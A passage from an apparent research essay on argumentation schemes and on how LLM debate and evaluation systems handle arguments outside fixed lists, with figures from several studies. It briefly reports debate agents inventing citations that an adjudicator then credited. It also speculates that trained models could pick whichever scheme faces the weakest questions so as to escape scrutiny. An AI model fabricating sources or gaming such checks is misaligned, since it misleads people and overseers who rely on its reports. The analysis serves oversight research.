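Theorists dispute whether a scheme's critical questions can ever be complete. Those who say they can't argue that schemes are defeasible, meaning they hold normally but not always, and that nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. Visser and colleagues note that some accounts treat critical questions as a static set of exceptions, and such a set is complete only if no other exceptions exist.

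A murder case in Cicero's *De Inventione*, which Walton and Gordon retell, illustrates how a list of standard arguments can miss the relevant one. Two travellers share a room at an inn, and one is carrying a lot of money. At night the innkeeper takes the money, kills its owner with the other traveller's sword and puts the sword back in its sheath. In the morning the surviving traveller calls his companion, gets no answer and leaves alone. Pursuers catch up with him and find blood on his sword. Cicero lists standard replies for the defence, such as that the accused had nothing to gain or that others had more. These are useful hints, but none of them raises the possibility that the innkeeper used the accused's sword. The truth comes out only after the innkeeper is caught committing another crime.

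But one can argue that a few general questions cover everything: are the premises true, does the conclusion follow from them in this case, and is there a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion? If the answers are yes, yes and no, it is hard to see what doubt about the argument could remain. If someone else used the traveller's sword, the blood doesn't show that he was the killer, so the true explanation of the blood falls under the second question.

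Both sides have a point, because they want different kinds of completeness. The three general questions correspond to the three attack types, so they are as complete in form as those types and depend on the same model of argument. But a defence lawyer who asks whether the conclusion follows still has to think of the innkeeper. Adding more specific questions makes the list more useful but doesn't make it complete.

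### How many arguments are there?

A list of argument forms can produce particular arguments if something supplies the facts. Carneades, the program that Walton and Gordon describe, fills the blanks in schemes with statements that the audience accepts. If those statements included "people in debt come under pressure to sell whatever they legally can", a scheme for negative consequences could help the program construct something like the pressure argument. Without that statement, no number of schemes would be enough. This limitation matters for oversight because the decisive fact may be one that the judge has not yet accepted.

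Handfield and colleagues provide a way to count the arguments that a fixed stock of statements allows. Their debates are about *n* propositions, each true or false. An argument has two premises and a conclusion, and can use any proposition or its negation. There are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ways to choose the first premise, the second premise and the conclusion, and 2³ = 8 ways to affirm or negate them. Every argument belongs to a group of six that rule out the same combination of beliefs, like the two versions of the argument about *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃. The number of distinct classes is therefore

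8*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ÷ 6.

The same reasoning extends to arguments with any number of premises. Each of the *n* propositions can be affirmed, negated or absent, which gives 3^*n* combinations. Removing those with fewer than two propositions leaves 3^*n* − 2*n* − 1.

| Propositions | Two-premise classes | Classes with any number of premises | Two-premise classes added by one more proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
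| 3 | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 | 960 | 59,028 | 360 |
| 100 | 1,293,600 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 39,600 |

These figures count possible combinations, most of which nobody would use. The model treats the propositions as logically independent, so it includes arguments whose premises are unrelated to their conclusions. One in eight of the two-premise classes also rules out the truth. The number of relevant arguments about organ sales is surely far below a million, even if a hundred propositions bear on the motion.

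The size of the space is also not what makes completeness of content impossible. For a fixed set of propositions, the rule behind the formula is complete in content, and a computer could print all 1,293,600 two-premise classes in moments. Similarly, a program that printed every possible sentence of moderate length would eventually print every short argument. But a debater would still have to search the printout for the argument that matters, and a taxonomy is supposed to save them that search. The rule also covers only the propositions that someone gave it.

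### New facts and new concepts

The last column of the table shows how many classes of argument a new fact adds after the designers have closed the list. One more proposition in a debate that already has 100 creates 39,600 new classes of two-premise argument. Most are worthless, but some may not be. If surgeons learned to transplant pig kidneys safely, that would weaken the claim that only payment can end the shortage. It might also weaken the pressure argument, because fewer buyers would want human kidneys. And it would raise the question of whether people may farm pigs for their organs, which none of the five themes for the organ motion covers.

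New concepts create a further problem, because the old vocabulary may be unable to express propositions that use them. According to *A Means-End Classification Of Argumentation Schemes*, treatises on law list hundreds of topics for lawyers to use, including the rule that if a man and a woman call each other "spouse", a court may presume that they are married. Even a careful author writing such a list before civil partnerships existed could not have included the corresponding rule for civil partners.

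The best reply is that a taxonomy doesn't need to anticipate any of this. Its categories can be broad, with debaters writing their specific arguments as free text inside them. The category "negative consequences" needed no revision when Rippon published the pressure argument in 2014, and it would need none for pig kidneys. Aristotle's topics work the same way, which helps explain why some are still in use.

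This reply succeeds as far as form is concerned, and it can also remove the restriction on what debaters may say. In the debate formula of Irving and colleagues, limiting the players to a list *T* changed the result because *T* left out some sentences in *S*. If debaters can put every sentence in *S* under some label, the list excludes nothing. But a system with only the five organ themes would still have to put the objection about farming pigs under Medical risk or leave it out.

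Even with suitable labels, whoever writes the free text has to supply the content, just as the Athenian speaker had to know about the other city's defeat.

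## What do current language-model systems do with arguments that do not fit?

In three recent systems, language models write the arguments themselves, while a fixed list controls how debaters may attack, which old speeches they can reuse, or which questions a judge asks, depending on the system. The systems differ in how they handle an argument that fits no entry on the list.

### CHAL and its 27 ways to attack

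In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Tommaso Giovannelli and Griffin Kent describe CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), a system that runs debates on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. Each AI agent gets a philosophical outlook, such as Empiricist or Supernaturalist, and sets out its position as a graph in which definitions, assumptions and evidence support claims, and the claims support a thesis. The agent also records open questions and "counterpositions", the strongest objections it knows to its own view.

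In each round, every agent challenges specific parts of the other agents' graphs. The defender refutes, concedes or defers the challenge. A separate adjudicator model then rules for the challenger, the defender or neither. Finally, the agents revise their graphs. An agent that lost an exchange must weaken part of its position and record the objection as a counterposition. Agents may also add new claims and evidence, or withdraw claims that have become too weak.

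The fixed list applies to the challenges. Each must declare one of the three ASPIC+ attack types and one of 27 strategies.

| Attack type | Strategies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | 10 | Dispute the evidence; question an assumption; show that the position harms particular people |
| Rebutting | 6 | Give a counterexample; offer another explanation; appeal to a stronger moral duty |
| Undercutting | 11 | Show that a step doesn't follow; show that the reasoning is circular; show that a term changes its meaning |

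The list has no "other" strategy, but agents can word their challenges as they like, so most objections would fit at least one of the listed strategies. If an opponent claimed that a ban on organ sales must harm poor people, an agent could present the pressure argument as harm to particular people, as a doubtful assumption or as a step that doesn't follow. Anyone counting strategies afterwards might therefore find the same argument under any of the three.

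A challenge also needs a target in the opponent's graph. An objection to the motion itself, such as that a ban and a market are not the only options, has an obvious target only if the opponent has stated an assumption about the question's scope. Otherwise, an agent can add the point to its own graph as a claim. CHAL lets agents invent labels for their claims, but each claim must include a prediction that evidence could refute. For the pressure argument, the prediction might be that lenders in a country with legal kidney sales would start asking debtors about their kidneys. A purely moral argument would be harder to state this way.

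The scoring affects which claims survive. Every claim has a strength between 0 and 1, and each agent tries to maximise the strength of its thesis. For *n* claims with average strength *s̄*, the default formula is

thesis strength = *s̄* × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1).

The strength of the thesis equals the sum of the claims' strengths divided by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of claims. A new claim therefore raises the score only if it is stronger than the thesis already is, and dropping any claim weaker than the thesis also raises the score. For example, an agent with three claims of strength 0.7 has a thesis strength of 0.525. Adding an argument that it rates at 0.4 would lower this to 0.5, even if that argument might decide the debate. The formula rewards agents for finding more good arguments, but it also gives them a reason to leave out arguments that seem weak but could prove important.

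### Labels that are not on the list

Giovannelli and Kent report how often agents used each attack type, but not how often they used each strategy. In their two-agent debates on free will, about 62% of challenges were undermining (attacking a premise), 34% were undercutting (attacking the reasoning), and under 4% were rebutting (arguing directly for the opposite conclusion). The list includes six strategies for rebutting, so the low share of rebuttals doesn't reflect a gap in the list.

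In one of the complete graphs that Giovannelli and Kent publish, 11 of the 21 counterpositions are labelled with a strategy that is not among the 27 on the closed list, although the label field is meant for listed strategies. The graph belongs to an Empiricist after five rounds, and the unlisted names include "appeal to ignorance", "correlation vs causation" and "conceptual gap". Agents write these records themselves, often after losing an exchange, so the original challenges may have had labels from the list. Even so, the software evidently accepted unlisted names, unless the agents were working from a longer list than the published one.

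Most of the agents' new names are finer categories of familiar objections rather than new kinds of argument. "Hasty generalization" is close to the listed strategy of challenging a conclusion's scope, and "appeal to ignorance" is a specific way a step can fail to follow. The extra names are more informative, but they would make a count of strategies unreliable unless someone merged them first.

Some of the counterpositions have a listed name that doesn't fit them. CHAL defines "over-extension" as a definition that is too broad. Four of the counterpositions have this label, but three of those object to the assumption that free will needs empirical evidence. The objection is reasonable and the label sounds right, but the published definition doesn't cover it. A search for disputes about definitions would return these three by mistake.

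Agents that are free to add content can also invent sources. In this graph, several pieces of evidence have sources that look invented, such as "Doe & Roe (2024)". In another debate, the adjudicator gave 0.8 out of 1 for logic to a defence that relied on "Doe et al. (2024)". The list includes a strategy for disputing evidence, but it is little use if nobody looks up the source.

### The same debate under different adjudicators

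CHAL can show how much a verdict depends on the judge. Giovannelli and Kent ran the free-will debate ten times under each of three adjudicators. The Empiricist and the Supernaturalist each kept their own starting beliefs from run to run, and OpenAI's o4-mini played every role. The agent with the higher average score across all exchanges won.

| What the adjudicator scored | Won by the Empiricist | Won by the Supernaturalist | Exchanges left unresolved |
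|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 | 2 | 7.8% |
| Logic and Kantian ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 11.8% |
| Kantian ethics | 2 | 9 | 73.2% |

The last row adds up to 11, presumably because of a tie. The result reversed because the ethics adjudicator treated the denial of free will as disrespect for people's autonomy. In one ruling it gave the Empiricist's case from neuroscience 0.1 and the challenge to it 0.9, without considering whether the evidence was good. The reversal is smaller than nine wins out of ten suggests, because the ethics adjudicator decided only about a quarter of the exchanges and both theses finished with a strength of 0.52.

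The observation that brain activity predicts choices helped the Empiricist with one adjudicator and harmed it with another, so a designer can't write a list of decisive arguments that is right for every adjudicator. Listing a type of argument also doesn't ensure that the agents use it. Seven of the 27 strategies concern ethics, but Giovannelli and Kent attribute the high unresolved rate to the agents' preference for logical points, which gave the ethics adjudicator little to judge.

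Even the same adjudicator was inconsistent. In two of the ethics debates, the Empiricist objected that legal systems hold people responsible without assuming free will, and the Supernaturalist gave much the same answer both times. The adjudicator accepted the answer in one debate and the objection in the other. Giovannelli and Kent see the inconsistency as a real tension within Kantian ethics, and they may be right. Even so, testing whether a missing argument would have changed a verdict requires judging the debate several times with the argument and several times without it.

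### Adding a third agent

Giovannelli and Kent also added a third agent, a Phenomenologist, who reasons from the structure of conscious experience. The adjudicator scored logic and ethics equally, and the 27 strategies stayed the same. With the third agent, the Empiricist's final thesis strength fell from 0.49 to 0.39 and the Supernaturalist's from 0.37 to 0.32. The number of counterpositions in each of their graphs nearly doubled, to 29 and 35. The agents' final positions varied less from one debate to the next.

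The Phenomenologist's challenges show that the agents supplied the new material. The Supernaturalist had defined moral desert as requiring genuine alternative possibilities, then used moral desert to argue for free will. The Phenomenologist objected that this definition assumes the conclusion. CHAL's list includes circular definitions, so this objection is allowed in any debate, but an agent still has to notice the circle.

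This result gives some support to the idea of filling a broad list by adding debaters with different outlooks. But adding the third agent also tripled the number of exchanges, from about 50 to 150 per debate, and each original agent had to answer twice as many challenges. More challenges from the same opponent might have had a similar effect. Separating the two explanations would require comparing debates with equal numbers of challenges.

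### R-Debater's seven labels

R-Debater tags speeches from past debates with seven schemes. Li and colleagues built its database from 1,000 debates in Chinese tournaments and tested the system on 32 others. In their published prompt, they instruct the tagging model, "Do not invent new scheme names", and tell it to return an empty result if no scheme applies. A second model rates each use of a scheme as poor, general, good or excellent.

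During a debate, the system extracts keywords from what the debaters have said, finds stored speeches that contain them, and keeps those most similar to the current debate. It then averages each scheme's scores, from 1 for poor to 4 for excellent, across those speeches, counting 0 where the scheme is absent. It keeps only the schemes that average more than 2 and uses the speeches that contain them as examples for the model that writes the next speech.

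Suppose the search finds five speeches. Four contain a good causal argument, rated 3, so that scheme averages 4 × 3 ÷ 5 = 2.4 and the system keeps it. Two contain an excellent appeal to expert opinion, rated 4, so that scheme averages only 2 × 4 ÷ 5 = 1.6 and the system drops it. Because the highest rating is 4, a scheme that appears in half of the speeches or fewer can never average more than 2. The rule therefore favours types of argument that are common in similar debates, and it can drop an unusual argument even when that argument is decisive.

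A speech with no tags scores 0 for every scheme and can never become an example, even if it is the closest match in the database. Untagged speeches are probably rare, because the speeches run to 1,000–1,500 characters and would nearly always contain at least one of the seven schemes. An unlisted argument can therefore still appear in an example if the same speech also contains a listed one.

The tags are more likely to hide differences between the arguments they do cover. The prompt's definition of "negative consequence" includes taking an opponent's principle to an absurd conclusion, for example, arguing that if harder is always better, even jumping off a roof would be justified. The pressure argument predicts real harm to people and would probably get the same tag, even though the two arguments need different replies.

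The search can also miss an argument for reasons unrelated to tags. For example, the database might contain the pressure argument in a speech about commercial surrogacy. If the debaters on organ sales haven't yet mentioned debt or poverty, the keywords may not lead to that speech, and it may not closely resemble the debate so far. Searching for material that resembles the debate works well for developing a point somebody has made, but less well for finding a point that everyone has missed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system may also produce outdated or poorly matched arguments if its database lacks variety or isn't kept up to date.

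Two later steps may have opposite effects on arguments that fit no scheme. The first reconstructs the opponent's reasoning and describes its flaws in ordinary language, without having to choose a scheme. In a debate on workplace culture, it identified the opponent's assumption that questioning authority must lead to disorder, and the reply built on that. A judging model then checks every draft for "scheme compliance", relevance and support for the assigned side, and drafts that fail go back for revision. Li and colleagues don't define compliance. If it means using the schemes that survived the search, the check could remove an original argument that the model had written without help from the database.

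### How well does R-Debater work?

R-Debater produces good speeches by Li and colleagues' measures. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, it scored 0.822 on an automatic measure of persuasiveness, logic and factual support. The earlier multi-agent system Agent4Debate scored 0.783, GPT-4o with simple retrieval 0.770, and GPT-4o with only a prompt 0.641. Twenty members of a university debating association preferred R-Debater's speech in 76% of comparisons among the four systems.

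The comparison between R-Debater and a plain prompt comes closest to testing arguments from a fixed list against unrestricted argument, but the two systems differ in much more than the list. R-Debater also retrieves evidence, looks for flaws and revises its drafts. Simple retrieval alone closes most of the gap, mainly by raising the score for factual support from 0.226 to 0.609.

Li and colleagues also removed the argumentation schemes and left the rest of the system in place. With a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, the score fell from 0.831 to 0.528, the largest drop from removing any component. This suggests that schemes help, but all three larger models scored above 0.528 with a plain prompt and no schemes. Because R-Debater uses schemes to choose its examples, removing them may have damaged retrieval as well as freeing the model from the list. A better test would keep the retrieval and let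 the labelling model add new scheme names.

The labels are fairly reliable, in that the model applies the categories much as human experts do. On average, the model and the experts agreed on 74% of the schemes that either assigned to a speech. But even perfect agreement wouldn't show how many arguments the categories omit.

### Thirteen schemes and a fallback

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert use a list to determine which questions a model has to answer. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas in which no option is clearly right, and each model reached a verdict in its own words. They separately examined the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave to the reader.

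For each text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the most prominent argument scheme from a list of thirteen, including arguments from consequences, an established rule and analogy. It then adapted that scheme's critical questions to the people and stakes in the dilemma. Two judge models scored whether the claims in the answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

If none of the thirteen schemes fits, Claude can choose from about 45 others. This is much better than a single "other" label, because it records what kind of argument the model made. But a fallback scheme may have no critical questions. The model then has nothing to answer, and its argument gets less scrutiny than an ordinary one just because it is unusual.

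Suppose a nurse must decide whether to report a patient's relative, and a model's answer is yes, on the grounds that the patient's bruises are a sign of abuse. Argument from sign is not one of the thirteen schemes. If its question set were empty, nobody would ask whether something else could explain the bruises. An easy remedy would be to fill any empty set with a few general questions, such as whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows.

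Henselmans and colleagues don't state how often Claude used the fallback, but their other figures suggest it was at most about 1% of the time. They report how often the eight most common schemes in a model's reasoning reappeared in its justification, with a confidence interval for each rate. We can work out the number of cases from the rate and its interval. For example, a rate of 60% with an interval from 40.7% to 76.6% implies 15 cases out of 25. By this method, the eight schemes account for about 1,586 of the 1,600 reasoning texts that could be classified. All eight are among the original thirteen, so Claude used the fallback for at most about 14 texts.

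Thirteen schemes were enough to classify nearly every text, in large part because one of them is very broad. In value-based practical reasoning, someone recommends an action because it serves a goal that their values support. Almost any answer to a moral dilemma can be read this way, and the scheme accounted for about 72% of the reasoning texts and 67% of the justifications. By the measure used earlier for vague categories, a label that fits 72% of texts provides only about half a bit of information.

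Choosing a single scheme for each text probably loses more than the fallback does. If the model adds that protecting the patient matters more than keeping the family's trust, Claude might reasonably classify the whole answer as value-based practical reasoning. The questions would then be about goals, values and alternatives, and the argument about the bruises would go unexamined even though the verdict depends on it. Claude also had instructions not to introduce facts that the dilemma doesn't mention, so it couldn't point out that the patient takes a drug that causes bruising.

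### What the critical questions revealed

The models generally defended themselves well. The judges found at least one failure in 18.2% of the defences they scored, and two models produced about two thirds of these. Failure rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Llama 3.3 at 51%. In 89.6% of cases the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and a person settled the rest. This agreement does not cover the choice of schemes, which Claude made alone, and Henselmans and colleagues report no check of those choices against human labels.

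In nearly all failures, the answers didn't provide sufficient grounds for the conclusion. Models became less definite under questioning but rarely contradicted themselves or changed the subject. Defences with weak grounds used words like "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often than the others. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scoring can't distinguish evasion from justified caution. This matters for arguments that a list leaves out, because a model given a good new objection should often qualify its view. A method that penalises this could make that model look worse than one that ignores the objection.

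The scheme in a model's justification differed from the one in its reasoning for at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were twice as common in justifications (about 16%) as in reasoning (about 8%). Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short answer to a reader. They found no sign that models chose schemes to avoid hard questions, and the common schemes were about equally easy to defend.

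Training could make models use the fallback more often. The questions a model faces depend on the argument it presents, so rewarding it for surviving them could teach it to present its case under whichever scheme has the weakest questions or, ideally, none. Rare use of the fallback by models that were never trained against this test is therefore weak evidence that models trained against it would also use it rarely.

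### What happens to an unlisted argument?

The table sets the three systems side by side.

| | CHAL | R-Debater | Henselmans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 attack types and 27 strategies | 7 schemes | 13 schemes, with about 45 in reserve |
| Free | Wording of challenges; new claims and evidence | Text of speeches; descriptions of an opponent's flaws | The verdict, reasoning and answers |
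| An argument outside the list | Goes under the nearest strategy, or sometimes under a new name | Gets no tag; the speech drops out as an example if it has no other tags | Gets a reserve scheme, perhaps with no questions |
| Main risk | Misleading counts | Unusual arguments don't get reused | Unusual arguments escape scrutiny |
| Tested against the same system without a list | No | Only by removing schemes altogether | No |

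None of the three lists is as restrictive as IBM's ready-made claims. A language model could make the pressure argument in any of these systems, but the lists affect whether anything prompts the model to produce it, whether other debaters can find it later, and whether anyone tests it.

### What a fixed list buys

One good reason for designers to accept these risks is that a list makes a debate easier to audit. In CHAL, every challenge has a declared type and a specific target, so anyone can trace why an agent weakened a claim. The declared types also made it easier to notice that the agents hardly ever rebutted a conclusion directly. An auditor still has to read a sample of the challenges as well as count the labels, because of the unlisted names and forced fits.

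Lists also make results easier to compare. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, two models that argue from consequences face the same basic questions, so a difference in their scores is less likely to arise because one faced a cleverer critic. In a free debate, a model might do well only because its opponent missed the obvious objection.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of a list is that it makes critics challenge arguments systematically. A critic working from one will ask whether the evidence is reliable and whether the conclusion follows, even when the argument sounds convincing. Pilots use checklists for a similar reason, since experienced people forget routine steps. Even an incomplete list provides this benefit, as long as critics may raise other objections after finishing it, but none of the three systems gives them an explicit way to do so.

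None of the three studies compared its list with free debate under otherwise equal conditions, so it is unknown how large these benefits are or how many arguments are missed as a result. A simple experiment could test this for CHAL. One group of agents would declare a strategy for each challenge, as they do now, and another would challenge freely, with the same models, questions, number of turns and adjudicators. Researchers could then check which arguments appeared in only one group and whether adding them to the other group's debates changed any rulings. A five-round debate between two agents costs about $2, so a hundred would cost about $200.

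## Do language models supply the arguments a list leaves out?

A fixed list of arguments might omit one that matters. Designers could drop the list and ask a language model an open question. Models have learned from far more debates than any designer has read, so they might raise the missing arguments. Designers could also keep the list but have a model write it. How well either approach works depends on how much of the range of human argument a model covers when nobody gives it categories.

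### Models against invited writers

The most direct evidence comes from *Argument Collapse*, in which Yekyung Kim, Yapei Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and models on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 debates in the New York Times series Room for Debate, and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. Five leading models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays without web access, under three kinds of instruction:

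- A plain prompt contained only the debate question, and each essay came from a separate request.
- A variety prompt asked for as many essays as there were human writers, usually about five, in a single request. They had to differ as much as possible in stance, central claim and supporting arguments.
- A guided prompt added one human writer's main argument, background and tone.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main and supporting arguments from every essay. It labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs counted as matches. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. When judging whether a pair matched, they agreed with each other 90% of the time, and each agreed with Gemini 93% of the time. They agreed much less often on the exact label.

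### What does a fifth writer add?

Debates differ in their number of writers, so Kim and colleagues calculated the unique rate, the share of arguments that match no other, for samples of a fixed size. Suppose a group has *G* writers, and *d*ᵢ of the others make the same main argument as writer *i*. If we put writer *i* in a random sample of *m* writers, the chance that nobody else in the sample makes that argument is

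C(*G* − 1 − *d*ᵢ, *m* − 1) ÷ C(*G* − 1, *m* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the writers. Kim and colleagues set *m* to five, or to the number of human writers if there were fewer.

For example, suppose seven people write about organ sales, and Ann and two others make the same argument. There are 15 ways to choose four of the others to group with Ann, and only one leaves out both people who agree with her. So her argument contributes 1/15 to the average, while an argument nobody else makes contributes 1.

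With *m* = 5, the unique rate is the chance that a fifth writer brings a main argument that the other four did not. It is the Good–Turing calculation for a very small sample. The rate was 65.3% for the New York Times writers and 3.4% for the models with a plain prompt. In the Boston Review forums, it was 78.6% for the writers and 18.4% for the models.

The design probably exaggerates this gap. Editors invited the human writers and presumably wanted them to disagree, so five people chosen at random might repeat one another more. Each model contributed one representative argument to the comparison, which hides any variation among its own essays. But these choices are unlikely to explain a difference of 62 percentage points. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain it either, since the gap also appeared in six Boston Review forums from May 2025 onwards, most of them too recent to be in at least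 one model's training data.

One of the debates was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took the same view, and others wrote about hand washing, advertising or the search for the sacred in purification rituals. The models may converge less on such compromises in a formal debate, where each debater has to defend an assigned side.

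### Asking for variety

The variety prompt made the models' essays much more varied. By a slightly different calculation that uses every writer in a debate, 62% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 45% (GPT) to 82% (Gemini) for a single model's essays. Although Gemini's essays were more varied than the human ones, they covered only 55% of the distinct human arguments, and the other models covered between 50% and 55%.

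Pooling the arguments from all five models raised the recovery rate to 73.9%. Together, the models found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. These rates imply that about four fifths of the distinct human arguments were each made by only one person, and that these include nearly all the arguments the five models missed.

The models also tended to miss the same arguments. If each had missed half of them independently, all five would have missed only about 3% (0.5⁵), but all five missed 26%. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, for example, one of the four human writers proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance, but none of the models did. Because the models' omissions overlap, asking a second model to check the first one's list is less useful than it sounds.

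Recovering half of the human arguments may not be a poor result. Only 38% of the human essays shared a main argument with another essay in the same debate, so a model with about five attempts found a given human argument more often than the other writers did. This comparison is rough, since the editors probably chose writers who would disagree, and only the model was trying to cover many positions. Even so, the 50–55% figure doesn't show that models cover a narrower range of arguments than a human panel of the same size. A fairer test would be to ask a second panel of writers the same questions and count how many of the first panel's arguments they recovered.

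### Arguments that no human writer made

Between 40% and 52% of the main arguments that models produced with the variety prompt matched nothing in the human essays, and the figure was 72% for the Boston Review forums. Some of these arguments may be noise, but others are reasonable points that the human writers happened not to make. For example, when asked whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on their tables, three of the five models argued for removing them to reduce sodium intake. That argument is surely relevant, but none of the six human writers made it.

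Of the human arguments, 62% also had no match among those made by other people in the same debate, so a missing match is weak evidence that an argument is bad. With only about five writers per debate, the human sample is far from a complete reference list.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's extra viewpoints are valid and removing paraphrases, because otherwise a model can appear to cover more just by generating more. In a debate, the opponent can do some of this checking by attacking bad arguments. Extra arguments still take up time, and some bad ones will persuade the judge, but debaters can't attack or defend an argument that nobody raises.

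### Supporting arguments

An essay's supporting arguments matter at least as much for oversight as its main argument, since they contain most of the facts a judge could check. Kim and colleagues compared supporting arguments in 16 debates where people and models had made the same main argument. They found that 41.0% of the human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% for models with the plain prompt and 22.9% with the variety prompt. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent arguments count, they rise to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for the plain prompt, though the gap between the two stays about the same.

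People cited particular cases or concrete measures, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic, more often than models did, while models relied more on general principles and unnamed research. On organ sales, a model's answer might include the claim that a market exploits the poor without explaining how the option to sell could expose someone to pressure from creditors. The pressure argument has been in print since 2014, so a model may well have learned it. An argument that depends on an obscure local fact is probably more likely to be left out.

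Giving models a writer's main argument, background and tone did little to help them find people's reasons. Human and model supporting arguments overlapped by 43% with this guided prompt and 44% with the plain prompt.

### Other measures of coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many human viewpoints, rather than arguments, a model's answers represent. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States to answer 60 questions on politics and values. Participants wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, and the answer's score was the share of viewpoints it covered.

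Gun control, for example, had six viewpoints. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws and people with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 33%. If each viewpoint were weighted by the number of people who held it, the same answer would score about 66%. The unweighted score is a form of coverage by distinct argument, which is the more useful kind for oversight.

Individual models scored 35% to 41%, and choosing the best of the eight models' answers for each viewpoint raised the score to 68.7%. The models were older than those in *Argument Collapse*, and each gave an ordinary answer rather than one meant to cover every view. The rating threshold may also be strict, because the answers often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

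Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, included a comparison with a second group of people, which Kim and colleagues did not. They converted each response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and counted a human response as covered if a model's response fell within a set distance of it. They then replaced the model's responses with an equal number from other people.

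The human group covered about 89% of the responses, while models averaged between 35% and 47% on three tasks. The models did worst on unusual human responses, and adding more models brought diminishing gains. This supports the view that models give a narrower range of responses than people. However, the tasks were finding uses for objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction, and the five models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

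| Study | What has to be covered | One model | Models pooled | Equal number of other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Argument Collapse*, variety prompt | Distinct main arguments | 50–55% | 73.9% | Not tested |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Viewpoints, as rated by people who hold them | 35–41% | 68.7% | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Individual creative responses | 35–47% | Below the human group | About 89% |

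Covering a viewpoint is also easier than covering the reasons for it, since people on the same side may have different reasons. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar difference in book reviews, where models covered far more of the individual topics that human reviewers raised than of the reviewers' overall perspectives on a book.

The wording of a prompt can reduce the range of opinions a model covers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in 1,200 Reddit threads and found that models covered fewer opposing opinions when the prompt revealed what the user believed. The software that matched opinions agreed with human raters 80% of the time and mostly erred by accepting related but different opinions as matches, so the measured coverage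 is probably too high. A designer who asks a model to list arguments should avoid revealing which side they favour.

### Giving models different personas

A common way to get a wider range of arguments from a model is to have it write as different people. *Debate-to-Write* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that uses GPT-3.5. The model invents a pool of personas, each with a short description and a claim about the topic, and selects three. The three personas discuss the topic with a critic until they agree on a plan, and the model then writes an essay from it.

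The full system produced only slightly more varied essays than a plain prompt. Hu and colleagues generated seven essays on each of 64 topics and scored how much their perspectives overlapped. The score was 73.77 for the plain prompt, 71.71 for the system without personas and 70.71 for the full system. They didn't compare the results with human arguments.

Their example suggests one reason for the small gain. The task was to argue against making museums free, and over three runs the model invented nine personas. Five of them, including a historian, a curator and a donor, argued in some form that museums would lose money. A sixth, a community organiser, argued for the wrong side. Personas with different jobs can still make the same argument, and a list of personas written by a model can have the same gaps as the model's essays.

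*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested which parts of such systems increase variety, using seven models and 100 questions. Most of the gain came from a single sentence giving the model an occupation, such as elementary school teacher. Adding age, race and other demographic details didn't consistently help, and with some models it reduced variety. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

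The variety prompt may have worked better than the instruction in Yao's test because it asked for several essays in one request, so the model could make each one different from those it had already written. In Yao's test, the model answered each request without seeing its other answers, so it could easily give the same supposedly diverse answer every time. An instruction to say something new may therefore work better inside a debate, where the model can read the earlier turns.

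Yao also found that separate answers, follow-up interviews and group discussions produced largely different opinions, so it may be better to combine these formats than to perfect one of them. Yao measured how widely the opinions varied, not how many human opinions they covered, so some of the added variety may be of little use.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) concludes that the personas that best represent a population may not produce the widest range of ideas. A few personas with unusual knowledge are probably more useful for finding missing arguments than a representative sample.

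### Evaluators that prefer common arguments

Even if a model produces a rare argument, later steps may remove it. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which developers use in training to predict which responses people will prefer. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument was unique with essays whose main argument also appeared in another essay. All six evaluators favoured the common arguments. For human essays, they did so in 59% to 75% of debates, though the lowest figure was not statistically significant.

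The evaluators may still have been right. Some arguments may be common because they are good, and the study did not assess the arguments' soundness. The evaluators also didn't see an opponent's reply, so a rare argument that refuted the other side would have received no credit for doing so. But rewarding debaters with scores like these could teach them to avoid unusual arguments, and using the scores to shorten a long list of candidate arguments would probably remove some of the rarest.

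### Taxonomies written by models

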